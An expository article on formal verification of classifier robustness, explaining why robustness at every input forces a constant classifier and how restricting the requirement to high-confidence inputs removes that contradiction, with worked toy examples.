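# Global robustness of classifiers restricted to high-confidence inputs

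## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust at one input, and at every input?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of n classes. For example, a digit reader labels a scanned image with one of ten digits, and a credit model labels an applicant a good or bad risk. Many classifiers in use are neural networks. In a great many trained networks, a change to the input too small for a person to see or hear can flip the predicted class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery of this weakness to two groups working independently, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's group named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

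A classifier is robust at an input if no small change to that input alters the predicted class. Researchers in formal verification, which proves mathematical statements about programs, have built many tools that prove robustness for one input at a time. A classifier is globally robust if it is robust at every input. No useful classifier meets this definition literally, so several groups now require robustness only at inputs where the classifier's confidence is high.

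### From an input to a class

The input is a vector x = (x_1, ..., x_m) of m real numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a vector of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. A feed-forward network passes this vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The last of these steps yields n real numbers z_1, ..., z_n, one per class, known as logits. The predicted class, class(x), is the one with the highest logit. (Ties need some fixed rule, such as taking the lowest index.)

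Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

softmax(z)_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + ... + e^(z_n))

Rescaling the logits does not change the order of the classes. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest rescaled value as the confidence, conf(x). Because the formula only rescales the logits, a classifier with confidence 0.9 is not necessarily right nine times in ten, though people often read conf(x) as a probability.

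A toy classifier small enough to work out by hand will help here. Its input is a two-pixel image of two lamps, at most one of them lit, with x_1 the brightness on the left and x_2 the brightness on the right. The classes are "left", "right" and "dark", and the logits are

z = (4x_1, 4x_2, 1).

For the image (0.75, 0.5) the logits are (3, 2, 1). Their exponentials are about 20.09, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 30.19, so softmax gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The class is "left" and the confidence is 0.665.

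The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, here 3 − 2 = 1. With two classes, margin and confidence determine each other. With three or more, inputs with the same margin can have different confidences. The image (0.5, 0.25) has logits (2, 1, 1), so its margin is also 1, but its confidence is only 0.576 because both other logits are just 1 below the highest. This distinction matters when comparing papers because *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) calls the margin "confidence".

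The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two or more classes tie for the highest logit. In the toy example, it consists of the diagonal x_1 = x_2 from (0.25, 0.25) upwards, plus two line segments that enclose the dark corner, where both pixels are below 0.25. On the boundary, the margin is 0 and the top two softmax values are equal, so neither can exceed one half.

### Robustness at one input

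Whether a change is small depends on how it is measured, and most of the literature uses one of two norms. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the L2 norm is its straight-line length. The ball of radius ε around x is the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. For an image with two pixels, the L-infinity ball is a square with sides of length 2ε, and the L2 ball is a disc. The two norms can differ greatly in high dimensions. For example, changing all 784 pixels of an image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in L-infinity and 2.8 in L2.

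A classifier is locally robust at x with tolerance ε if

for all x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x′) = class(x).

The smallest change that flips the toy classifier's label at (0.75, 0.5) is to dim the left pixel and brighten the right one until they are equal. Under L-infinity, both pixels can move by the full ε, so they become equal at ε = 0.125. Under L2, the distance to the diagonal, where the pixels are equal, is 0.25/√2, or about 0.177. The toy classifier is therefore locally robust at this image for every ε below 0.125 under L-infinity and below about 0.177 under L2.

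Brau and colleagues define a verifier as a program that takes a classifier, an input and a radius, and either proves local robustness or returns "unknown". A verifier is complete if it also produces a counterexample whenever local robustness fails. Many verifiers work by searching for a counterexample, so "unsat" means that none exists and the property holds, while "sat" means that the search found one. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a test checks only one input vector, whereas a proof covers every vector in the region, and even a small ball contains infinitely many.

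A certificate is a radius within which the class provably cannot change. Brau and colleagues give one that is easy to compute for networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, a number such that moving the input by some distance moves the logit vector by at most L times that distance. The certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L for the L2 norm, and the margin divided by 2L for L-infinity. The toy example has L = 4 in both norms, so at (0.75, 0.5) the formula gives 1/(4√2) ≈ 0.177 and 1/8 = 0.125, which are exactly the true distances to the boundary. A certificate is only a lower bound, usually smaller than the true distance, and a loose estimate of L can make it too small to be useful.

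### What a local certificate is worth

A certificate guarantees that no disturbance below the stated size, malicious or accidental, changes the answer at this input. It does not guarantee that the answer is right. Suppose both lamps are off, but the sun glints off the left one and the camera records (0.95, 0.1). The logits are (3.8, 0.4, 1), the class is "left", and the confidence is 0.914. The margin of 2.8 gives an L-infinity certificate of 0.35, so the prediction is confident and certifiably stable, but it is wrong. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong at x stays so throughout the certified neighbourhood. Certifying correctness would require ground truth at the moment of prediction, which no current method has. The field therefore reports robust accuracy, the probability that an input drawn from a given distribution is both correctly classified and locally robust.

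(Some definitions build the correct class in. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, for example, starts from a sample whose correct class is known and requires that class throughout the ball. This works for labelled test data. For an arbitrary input there is no label to start from.)

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that verifiers prove properties of a theoretical network that uses real-valued arithmetic, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results.

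The limitation that leads to global robustness is that a certificate covers only one ball. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that most local verifiers check such balls one by one, although the aim is to understand all the relevant ones. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give three reasons why that aim remains unattainable: the input space has too many dimensions for a finite set of neighbourhoods to cover it in practice, robustness in the checked neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in the others, and each check takes long enough that running a very large number of them is impractical.

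Some arithmetic shows how bad the first problem is. In the space of 784-pixel images, an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 is a cube of side 0.2, so covering the whole space takes at least 5^784 cubes, or about 10^548. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. The second problem is logical. If a classifier has a certificate at each of those images, you could relabel everything outside the 60,000 balls arbitrarily and every certified statement would still be true.

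Certificates on a finite set of inputs support a statistical claim. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines the robustness of a network over a dataset as the share of the dataset's inputs that are certifiably robust. If the dataset is a fair sample of the inputs the network will receive, that share estimates how often new inputs will be certifiably robust. It does not identify which ones, and the estimate does not carry over to inputs from a different source. A user whose network has a known Lipschitz constant can also compute a certificate for each new input with a single pass through the network. This is an alternative to proving robustness for all inputs in advance, but the user learns whether an input gets a useful radius only when it arrives.

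### Robustness at every input

Unrestricted global robustness is local robustness at every point of the input domain. Athavale and colleagues write it with two universal quantifiers:

for all x and for all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(x′).

A classifier is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer at x and at every input x′ within a small fixed distance of x. It is globally robust if this holds for every x. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, includes the global condition with x′ written as x + δ, where δ is any small perturbation. On a connected domain such as R^m, only a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere can satisfy the global condition.

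The term "global robustness" also refers to a related property that is easy to satisfy. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a network globally robust if inputs within ε of each other always produce outputs within δ of each other. The toy classifier meets this definition with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.04, since no logit changes more than four times as fast as a pixel, but its predicted class can still change when the input changes by 0.01. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object to definitions based on output differences because users of a classifier care about whether the class changes. From here on, "global robustness" means the version about classes.

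### Why one run cannot reveal a violation

With the second quantifier, a counterexample consists of two inputs instead of one. The toy answers "left" on (0.51, 0.50) and "right" on (0.50, 0.51). Neither answer is wrong by itself. A classifier that answers "left" everywhere is globally robust and would also answer "left" on the first input, so that run alone can't refute global robustness. But the two images are 0.01 apart in L-infinity and have different classes, so together they refute global robustness for ε = 0.01. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) says of such a pair, "Only in pair, these inputs form a counterexample."

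Local robustness is a safety property in the usual sense, because a single run can show a violation. The reference input is fixed and its class is known beforehand, so any run on a nearby x′ that yields another class violates the property. Global robustness is a 2-safety property, meaning that two runs of the same system can show a violation but one run cannot.

The idea comes from computer security. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, observed that many security policies concern relations between executions, so whether one execution is acceptable depends on what happens in another. One such policy is that the actions of users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance see. They called properties of whole sets of executions hyperproperties, and introduced a class called k-safety, which includes 2-safety. The framework carries over easily to neural networks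 because a deterministic feed-forward network has exactly one run per input, so a pair of runs corresponds to a pair of inputs.

The literature sounds divided on how much harder this makes verification. Seshia and colleagues remark that 2-safety properties are in theory not much harder to verify than ordinary safety properties. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, say that verifying them notoriously takes more computation. Both can be right. Reducing a 2-safety property to an ordinary one is simple, because two copies of the network placed side by side form one larger network, and a statement about pairs of runs of the original becomes a statement about single runs of the larger network. But the larger network has twice as many inputs and neurons, and the proof has to cover the whole domain, whereas a local proof covers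 one small ball.

### Which inputs count as "every input"?

"For all x" means nothing until someone names the set that x ranges over, and the literature uses several.

The mathematically simplest domain is all of R^m, and Athavale and colleagues (2024) define their networks on it. For images, this domain includes vectors that no camera could produce, such as those with brightness values of −300 or 5,000.

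Verification tools mostly work on a bounded box such as [0,1]^m. Boetius and Leue take the normalised pixel space as their example, and the 2026 method of Athavale and colleagues assumes a box-shaped input space. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use [0,1] for each pixel and clip perturbed values to this range. The choice of input space affects how high confidence can get, as well as what happens at the edges. In the toy example, confidence on the box [0,1]^2 reaches at most 0.936, at the images (1, 0) and (0, 1), while on R^2 it gets arbitrarily close to 1.

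Users usually have in mind a third set, the meaningful inputs, which are images that show a digit, a road or a lamp. Most of the box is visual noise, and a classifier's behaviour there may not matter. Restricting the domain to meaningful inputs can change whether a classifier is globally robust. Suppose that real lamp images always have either one pixel at 0.8 or above and the other at 0.2 or below, or both pixels at 0.05 or below. Any two such images that the toy classifier puts in different classes are then at least 0.6 apart in L-infinity distance. The toy classifier is therefore globally robust on these images for every ε below 0.6, although it is not globally robust on the full box for any positive ε.

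However, nobody can write down the set of meaningful inputs for real tasks. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen say that a formal characterisation of it generally does not exist, and they treat the box as an over-approximation. A proof over the box holds for every subset of the box, including the unknown meaningful one. But a counterexample from the box may be a pair of noise images, and then it is little evidence of how the classifier behaves in use.

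Seshia and colleagues suggest describing the scene instead of the pixels. A scene description s would list the cars, the pedestrians and the shape of the road, and a rendering procedure would turn it into an image. Robustness would then mean that similar scenes get similar outputs. This approach requires scene descriptions and a renderer, and they say much work remains on both.

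## Why does robustness at every input force a constant classifier?

If a classifier is robust at every input, you can move any input by ε without changing its class. The classifier is also robust at the new input, so you can move by ε again. Enough of these moves lead from any point of R^m to any other, so every point has the same class.

### The proof

Suppose a function f gives each point of R^m exactly one class and is globally robust for some ε > 0, meaning that any two points at most ε apart get the same class.

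Take two different points x and y and call the distance between them d. Let k = ceil(d/ε), which is d/ε rounded up to a whole number. Place k + 1 evenly spaced points on the segment from x to y:

p_i = x + (i/k)(y − x), for i = 0, 1, ..., k.

Neighbouring points are d/k apart, which is at most ε because k is at least d/ε. So f(p_0) = f(p_1), f(p_1) = f(p_2), and so on up to f(p_k). Since p_0 is x and p_k is y, f(x) = f(y). Because x and y were arbitrary, f is constant.

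The toy lamp classifier isn't constant, so it must violate the property somewhere. With ε = 0.1 under L-infinity, the chain (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), ..., (0, 1) has ten steps. The classifier labels the first six points "left" (the tie at (0.5, 0.5) goes to the lower index) and the last five "right". The pair (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6) violates the property because the two points are within ε of each other but get different classes.

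The proof does not depend on logits, layers or training, and f need not be continuous, so it applies to decision trees and lookup tables as well as neural networks. It also holds for any norm. A smaller tolerance only makes the chain longer. Getting from an all-black image to an all-white one takes 10 steps at ε = 0.1 and a billion at ε = 10^−9, but both ends still have the same class.

The proof requires each input to have exactly one class. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) uses a looser convention in one construction, where a class counts as the answer if no other class scores higher, so tied classes can both count. Under that convention, a non-constant network can be robust everywhere. For example, suppose a network has a single input x and gives its two classes the scores max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1). Both scores are 0 on the whole interval from −1 to 1. If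 x is 0 or more, no point within distance 1 of x gives the second class a higher score than the first. If x is 0 or less, the same holds with the classes swapped. The network is therefore robust everywhere with ε = 1, although it picks the first class at x = 5 and the second at x = −5. If a rule breaks the ties, a network that is robust everywhere must again be constant.

The proof also gives a way to find violations of unrestricted global robustness without a verifier. We start with two inputs of different classes and run the classifier on their midpoint. The midpoint's class differs from that of at least one endpoint, so we keep that half of the segment and repeat. Each evaluation halves the distance. Two images in the pixel box [0,1]^m are at most 1 apart in L-infinity, so ten evaluations produce a pair with different classes less than 0.001 apart.

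### Which inputs do chains connect?

The same argument works for perturbations other than "move by at most ε", and for domains other than R^m. Fix a domain and a perturbation, meaning a rule that states which inputs x′ count as altered versions of x. A chain is a finite list of inputs in the domain in which each neighbouring pair consists of an input and an altered version of it, in either order. Put two inputs in the same set if a chain connects them. This splits the domain into separate sets, and the general result is:

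A classifier is robust to the perturbation at every input exactly when it is constant on each of these sets.

The proof above shows one direction: if the classifier is robust everywhere, consecutive inputs on a chain have the same class, so the classifier is constant on each set. The order within a pair doesn't matter, because "has the same class as" works both ways. Conversely, suppose the classifier is constant on each set. An input and an altered version of it form a one-step chain, so they lie in the same set and have the same class.

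You can therefore judge whether a robustness demand is reasonable from the connected sets alone. If there is only one set, the demand forces a constant classifier. If there are c sets and n classes, exactly n^c classifiers meet the demand, and the demand is reasonable only if at least one of them is useful.

A classifier that is robust at every input must still be constant if we restrict the inputs from R^m to the pixel box [0,1]^m. The segment between any two points of the box stays inside it, so a chain of at most ceil(1/ε) steps, each of L-infinity length at most ε, connects them.

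A topologically connected input space is sufficient to force a constant classifier, but not necessary. Stored images usually have 256 brightness levels, so they form a finite set in which neighbouring levels are 1/255 ≈ 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is at least 1/255, any two images can be linked by a chain of images in which each is within ε of the next, so a classifier that is robust at every image must give them all the same label. If ε is smaller, no other image lies within ε of a given image, so every classifier is trivially robust. Similarly, the negative results in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) hold for discretised inputs once ε is at least the discretisation step.

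**Separated clusters.** If the domain consists of two clusters of inputs more than ε apart, no chain crosses the gap, so a robust classifier can give each cluster its own class. This is why the toy classifier was globally robust on the realistic lamp images, where the "left" and "right" images are at least 0.6 apart and the dark images are at least 0.75 from either. For ε between 0.6 and 0.75, chains connect "left" with "right" but not with "dark", so a robust classifier could still distinguish lit from dark images, but not which lamp is lit. From 0.75 on, only constant classifiers are robust.

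A single input in the gap between the clusters can remove this exception. For example, a camera might record the image (0.5, 0.5) while one lamp fades and the other comes on. This image is 0.3 away from the nearest "left" image and from the nearest "right" image, so including it makes the two clusters merge at ε = 0.3 instead of 0.6.

A credit model might take income, which is a number, and employment status, which is a category. Athavale and colleagues (2024) count two different values of a categorical feature as 1 apart. If the tolerance on that feature is below 1, no chain can change the employment status, but chains can still take income from any value to any other. Each status therefore forms one connected set, so a robust model may use the status but must ignore income. Athavale and colleagues describe two earlier verification methods that split the input space by categorical features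 in this way. They object that the split rules out class changes caused by continuous inputs alone, so that both methods address only fairness.

If the tolerance instead lets any one feature take any value, a chain of inputs can connect any two inputs by changing one feature at a time, so the classifier must again be constant. Izza and Marques-Silva prove this case too, with distance defined as the number of features that differ.

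Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen study several perturbations, including an occlusion that blackens a fixed 3 by 3 square at the centre of an image. In a 28 by 28 image, this sets nine pixels to 0 and leaves the other 775 unchanged. Two images that agree on those 775 pixels have the same blackened version, so a chain of two steps connects them. Images that differ anywhere outside the square are never connected. A classifier is therefore robust to this perturbation exactly when it ignores the nine pixels. Any network whose weights on those nine inputs are zero is robust, and such a network can still distinguish all ten digits.

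Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen state the collapse more broadly than this allows. They write that no non-trivial classifier satisfies the unrestricted property for a non-trivial perturbation, because some inputs are close to the decision boundaries. But closeness to a boundary only matters if the perturbation can cross it. Blackening the patch moves an image in only nine of its 784 dimensions. If a network ignores those nine pixels, its boundaries run parallel to those dimensions, so the perturbation can't cross them. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's own optimisation problem allows perturbations that never change the class.

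Their remark is right for several natural perturbations, though sometimes only because of details such as clipping. If the patch may sit anywhere in a 28 by 28 image, a hundred patches can cover the image, so chains lead from every image to the all-black one and only constant classifiers are robust. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel. Without clipping, it preserves the differences between pixels, so any classifier that depends only on those differences is robust. With Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's clipping, however, repeated brightening turns every image white, so chains connect all images and such a classifier can fail to be robust.

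### How much of the space lies near a boundary?

The chain proof guarantees at least one pair of nearby inputs that the classifier puts in different classes. One such pair might not be a concern in a space as large as [0,1]^784, so the number of inputs whose class a small change can flip also matters.

For example, a classifier could label a 28 by 28 image "bright" if its pixel values add up to more than 392, and "dark" otherwise. If we draw images uniformly from the box, the pixels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. Their sum S then has mean 392, variance 784/12 ≈ 65.3 and standard deviation about 8.08. Because S is the sum of many independent terms, its distribution is very close to normal.

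Changing every pixel by ε in the same direction moves the sum by 784ε. The class can therefore flip when S is within 784ε of 392. With ε = 0.01 the sum moves by 7.84, which is 0.97 standard deviations, and a normal variable falls within 0.97 standard deviations of its mean about 67% of the time. (Pixels already within 0.01 of black or white can't always move the full distance, but this lowers the 7.84 by only about 0.04.)

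| ε (L-infinity) | Shift in the sum | In standard deviations | Inputs that can flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 1/255 (one grey level) | 3.07 | 0.38 | 30% |
| 0.01 | 7.84 | 0.97 | 67% |
| 0.03 | 23.5 | 2.91 | 99.6% |

For images with m pixel values and the analogous boundary at m/2, the shift is ε·√(12m) standard deviations, so the same ε can flip a larger share of inputs when the images are larger. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values, a change of 0.001 can flip about 82% of inputs instead of 8%.

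These numbers depend heavily on the boundary. Suppose the classifier uses only the first pixel and labels an image "bright" if that pixel is above 0.5. Then a change of 0.01 can flip the label only for images whose first pixel is between 0.49 and 0.51, which are 2% of all images.

Could a cleverer boundary do better than 2%? Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a result that nearly settles this. It is an isoperimetric inequality, a lower bound on how much a set of given volume must grow when you add every point within ε of it. If a set fills half of the unit cube, the enlarged set has volume at least

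Φ(√(2π)·ε),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The bound holds for both L2 and L-infinity, whatever the set's shape. For small ε it is almost exactly 1/2 + ε. Now take any classifier that splits the cube into two halves. Each half reaches into the other by a volume of at least about ε, so a change of ε can flip at least about 2ε of all inputs. At ε = 0.01 that is 2%, which is what the one-pixel classifier achieves. Shafahi and colleagues remark that their bound looks weak for L-infinity, but that there are sets whose growth nearly matches it, so a much better general bound is impossible.

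The same formula limits robustness much more severely for L2, because L2 distances in the cube can be as large as 28, the length of the diagonal of [0,1]^784. At ε = 1 the formula gives 0.994, so less than 1% of the cube can lie in one half and more than distance 1 from the other. Counting both halves, almost 99% of inputs can be flipped by a change of length 1, for every classifier that splits the cube evenly. A change of that length spread evenly over all the pixels alters each by about 0.036.

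The L2 bound doesn't depend on the dimension, while the diagonal of the cube grows as √m, so a fixed L2 change becomes tiny per pixel as images get larger. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) makes the same point using mean square error, which in high dimensions can be arbitrarily small and still be enough to push most points out of any set that fills less than half the space. The phenomenon also occurs in other shapes and with more than two classes. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises earlier results showing that if you divide a sphere, ball or cube into a few parts of non-negligible size, most points have a close neighbour in a different part.

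The results so far concern images drawn uniformly from the box, nearly all of which look like television static. Real images are concentrated in a very small part of the box. Shafahi and colleagues account for this with a constant U, the highest density that a class of images reaches relative to the uniform distribution. They multiply the uniform bound by U to bound the share of safe images in the class. At L2 distance 1 the uniform bound is about 0.006, so once U exceeds roughly 160, the new bound is above 1 and is uninformative. For example, a class spread evenly over 1/200 of the box has a U of 200.

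They also test whether high dimension itself makes a classifier easy to fool. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels gives the image four times as many dimensions. They prove that this doubles all L2 distances but otherwise leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged. They then compare these enlarged digits, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifier is far easier to fool, even after adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately altered images. They conclude that the data distribution matters more than the dimension. The 67% above therefore applies only to static and one particular boundary, and it does not predict how often a small change can flip the class of a real digit.

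### Does the collapse rule out certification?

Izza and Marques-Silva go much further, concluding from the collapse that nobody can certify the robustness of a non-trivial classifier. Their example has one input feature and five training points. The points 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. A standard software package fits a linear classifier that switches class at about 0.6946 and classifies all five training points correctly.

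They first prove the collapse itself, by looking at a segment between two inputs of different classes and finding a place where the class changes. They then go a step further and argue that every non-trivial classifier on real-valued inputs has a point where local robustness fails for every ε, however small. In the example this is the switching point. The chain proof alone does not give this, because it may produce a different pair for each ε. To get a single point, start at one end of the segment and go to the limit of the stretch on which the class stays the same. Points of different classes lie arbitrarily close to that limit. (This step needs the real numbers. On the rationals, a classifier that switches at √2 is locally robust at every input for some ε, although no single ε works for all of them.)

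Izza and Marques-Silva last turn to certification. They use a definition from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who call a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant in some set around it. The prediction is not constant in any ball around the switching point, so they conclude that certification is impossible. They apply this conclusion to VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers held since 2020, which tests local robustness at inputs sampled from existing datasets. They write that any classifier declared locally robust in this way "is guaranteed not to be so".

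They back this up with an experiment on 13 binarised networks, a type that suits logical solvers, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They encode two copies of each network and use a solver to search for two nearby inputs with different classes. The solver finds a pair for all 13, usually within seconds and at worst in 158 seconds. But the distances they use guarantee this result. One lets a single pixel change. You can turn any MNIST image into any other by changing one pixel at a time, in at most 784 steps, and bisecting the chain between two images with different classes finds such a pair in about ten evaluations. The other, for the MNIST networks, is an L-infinity change of 0.62, more than half the brightness range, so any two images are at most two steps apart.

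The mathematics is right, but the conclusion about certificates does not follow from it. With ε = 0.005, the ball around the training point 0.7 runs from 0.695 to 0.705. Every point in it is above the switching point, so the class is 1 throughout, whatever happens at 0.6946. Izza and Marques-Silva say it would be an error to declare robustness certified on the strength of such points. It would be an error to declare the whole classifier robust on that basis, but a verifier's proof of robustness at 0.7 applies only to that point.

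The borrowed definition also leaves the size of the set open, and the usual certificates let it vary with the input. A certificate based on the margin and a Lipschitz constant gives a radius that shrinks as the input approaches the boundary and is correctly 0 at the switching point. If the ball must have positive radius, the definition fails there, so the words "for any input" need an exception for boundary points, which in this example is a single number. A fixed ε is a much stronger requirement, since it fails on a whole strip of width 2ε.

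More basically, the collapse shows a fault in the specification. If the correct answers on a connected domain include both "left" and "right", they have to change somewhere, so even a classifier that is never wrong fails unrestricted global robustness, while one that always answers "left" passes. A property that rejects every correct classifier and accepts only useless ones can't help you decide which networks to trust. Researchers have responded by changing the definition. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, observes that local robustness can't hold at every point unless the model is degenerate, and adds an extra output for inputs that can't be certified. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues called the unrestricted property a "naive lifting" of local robustness and restricted it to high-confidence inputs.

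This reply answers only part of the criticism. Izza and Marques-Silva are right that calling a network "certified" after testing it at sampled inputs invites people to take the result as a proof for all inputs. They also anticipate the objection that real inputs follow a distribution, and answer that the distribution must be inferred from a negligible fraction of the input space and that an unlikely input can still occur.

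They leave open whether explicit constraints on the inputs could help. The result about connected sets partly answers this. Deleting unrealistic inputs from the domain helps only if it breaks every chain between inputs that should get different classes. Deleting 99% of the static from the pixel box doesn't help if the remaining images still form chains from a 3 to an 8.

The alternative is to keep the domain and exempt some pairs of inputs from the robustness requirement. The chain proof shows that a workable definition must exempt at least one pair on every chain from one class to another, so the exempt pairs together form an unbroken barrier between the classes. Low confidence is one way to identify these pairs.

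## How does restricting the demand to confident inputs remove the contradiction?

Softmax confidence is at most 1/2 on a decision boundary, because two classes tie there. A definition that requires robustness only where confidence exceeds some κ above 1/2 therefore exempts the boundary. If the logits are continuous, it also exempts a strip on either side, because confidence stays below κ near the boundary. A chain of small steps from a confident input of one class to a confident input of another must cross that strip, where the class can change without violating the definition.

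### From spam filters to neural networks

The idea comes from computer security. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), Chen, Liao and colleagues studied classifiers that detect spam accounts, spam links and websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. Each classifier computes one score F(x) and flags the input as malicious if F(x) ≥ 0. A function g, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−F)), turns the score into a probability. With the sigmoid, the classifier is equivalent to a two-class softmax classifier with logits (F, 0).

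A spammer can change some features of an account at almost no cost, such as the number of tweets or the length of the profile description. Other features are expensive. (Chen and colleagues looked up prices on an underground forum, where accounts with names of at most four characters cost about five times as much as accounts with longer names.) Call the set of cheap features J. Their "high confidence" property is

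for all x and x′ that differ only in features in J: g(F(x)) ≥ 0.98 ⇒ F(x′) ≥ 0.

If the classifier flags an account as malicious with probability 0.98 or more, changing only the cheap features cannot reverse that verdict. The property applies only to "malicious" verdicts, since a spammer gains nothing by making an innocent account look like spam.

Without the condition on confidence, the classifier would have to ignore every feature that is cheap for an attacker to change, just as the credit model had to ignore income. Ignoring those features would make it less accurate when nobody is trying to evade the filter. The condition lets the classifier still use them to decide borderline cases.

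Satisfying the property reduced accuracy only slightly. In the experiment on Twitter spam accounts, the attacker could change any one of eight cheap features. A standard ensemble of decision trees caught 87.0% of the spam with a false positive rate of 2.3%, but violated the property. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to satisfy the property and verified that it did. It caught 86.1% of the spam with a false positive rate of 2.6%.

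In 2024, Athavale and colleagues took up the idea for neural networks, crediting Chen's group. They protect every class, measure confidence by softmax and allow small changes to all features:

for all x and x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ ⇒ class(x) = class(x′).

This is asymmetric confidence-restricted robustness. The confident inputs of each class must lie more than ε away from all inputs of every other class, whether those are confident or not. (The same formula expresses fairness if you replace the first condition. The two inputs then have to differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender and be close in everything else.)

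Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the margin instead of softmax, and state the property for one class c at a time. For some δ > 0,

for all x and every x′ that the perturbation can produce from x: z_c(x) − max_{j≠c} z_j(x) ≥ δ ⇒ class(x′) = c.

If the perturbation is an L-infinity change of up to ε, the inputs of class c with margin at least δ must lie more than ε away from all inputs of the other classes. The threshold δ can differ between classes, so a digit classifier can have one for 2s and another for 7s. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also define a weaker, targeted version, which forbids only changes to one named class. For example, a designer might accept a perturbed dog image being classified as a cat, but not as a truck.

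In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues argued that the asymmetric property asks too much, and proposed a symmetric one:

for all x and x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ and conf(x′) > κ ⇒ class(x) = class(x′).

With this restriction, only confident inputs of different classes must lie more than ε apart. A confident input may have a close neighbour in another class, as long as the classifier is unsure about that neighbour. For example, a network might classify an image as a dog with confidence 0.95, but as a cat with confidence 0.6 after a few pixels change. If the system rejects every answer with confidence below 0.8, nobody will act on the "cat" answer.

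This argument works when the change ends in a low-confidence answer, but an attacker can also start from one. Suppose the original image is the one classified as "cat" with confidence 0.6, which the system would have passed to a person. Changing a few pixels makes the answer "dog" with confidence 0.95, and the system acts on it. The symmetric property allows this, but the asymmetric property forbids it because it covers every close pair in which at least one input is confident, whichever came first.

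### Where the chain breaks

A ten-step chain from (1, 0) to (0, 1) refuted unrestricted global robustness for the toy lamp classifier at ε = 0.1. Here are the confidences along the first part of that chain, with κ = 0.75. The remaining inputs mirror these.

| Input | Class | Confidence | Above 0.75? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | left | 0.936 | yes |
| (0.9, 0.1) | left | 0.897 | yes |
| (0.8, 0.2) | left | 0.832 | yes |
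| (0.7, 0.3) | left | 0.731 | no |
| (0.6, 0.4) | left | 0.590 | no |
| (0.5, 0.5) | left | 0.422 | no |
| (0.4, 0.6) | right | 0.590 | no |

The chain proof needs both ends of every step to have the same class. The asymmetric property guarantees this only for steps with at least one confident end, which are the first three and the last three. The symmetric property guarantees it only for steps with two confident ends, which are the first two and the last two. Neither property covers the step from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6), where the class changes.

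One harmless chain doesn't prove that the toy classifier satisfies either property, but here the exact limits are easy to find. On the box [0,1]^2, the exempt strip is narrowest where both lamps are bright. The image (1, 0.685) has class "left" and confidence 0.75. Dimming the left pixel and brightening the right one by about 0.157 makes them equal, and the nearest "right" image with confidence 0.75 is (0.685, 1), at a distance of 0.315. At κ = 0.75, the toy classifier therefore has the asymmetric property for ε up to about 0.157 and the symmetric property for ε up to about 0.315. ("Dark" never reaches a confidence above 0.576, so no dark image counts as confident here.)

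The result about connected sets also carries over. Two inputs are now linked if they are within ε of each other and at least one has confidence above κ (both, for the symmetric property). A classifier has the property exactly when it assigns a single class to each set of inputs connected by links. These links depend on the classifier, and low confidence near a decision boundary removes the links across it. The restricted properties therefore allow a decision boundary of any shape, provided confidence rises slowly enough on both sides.

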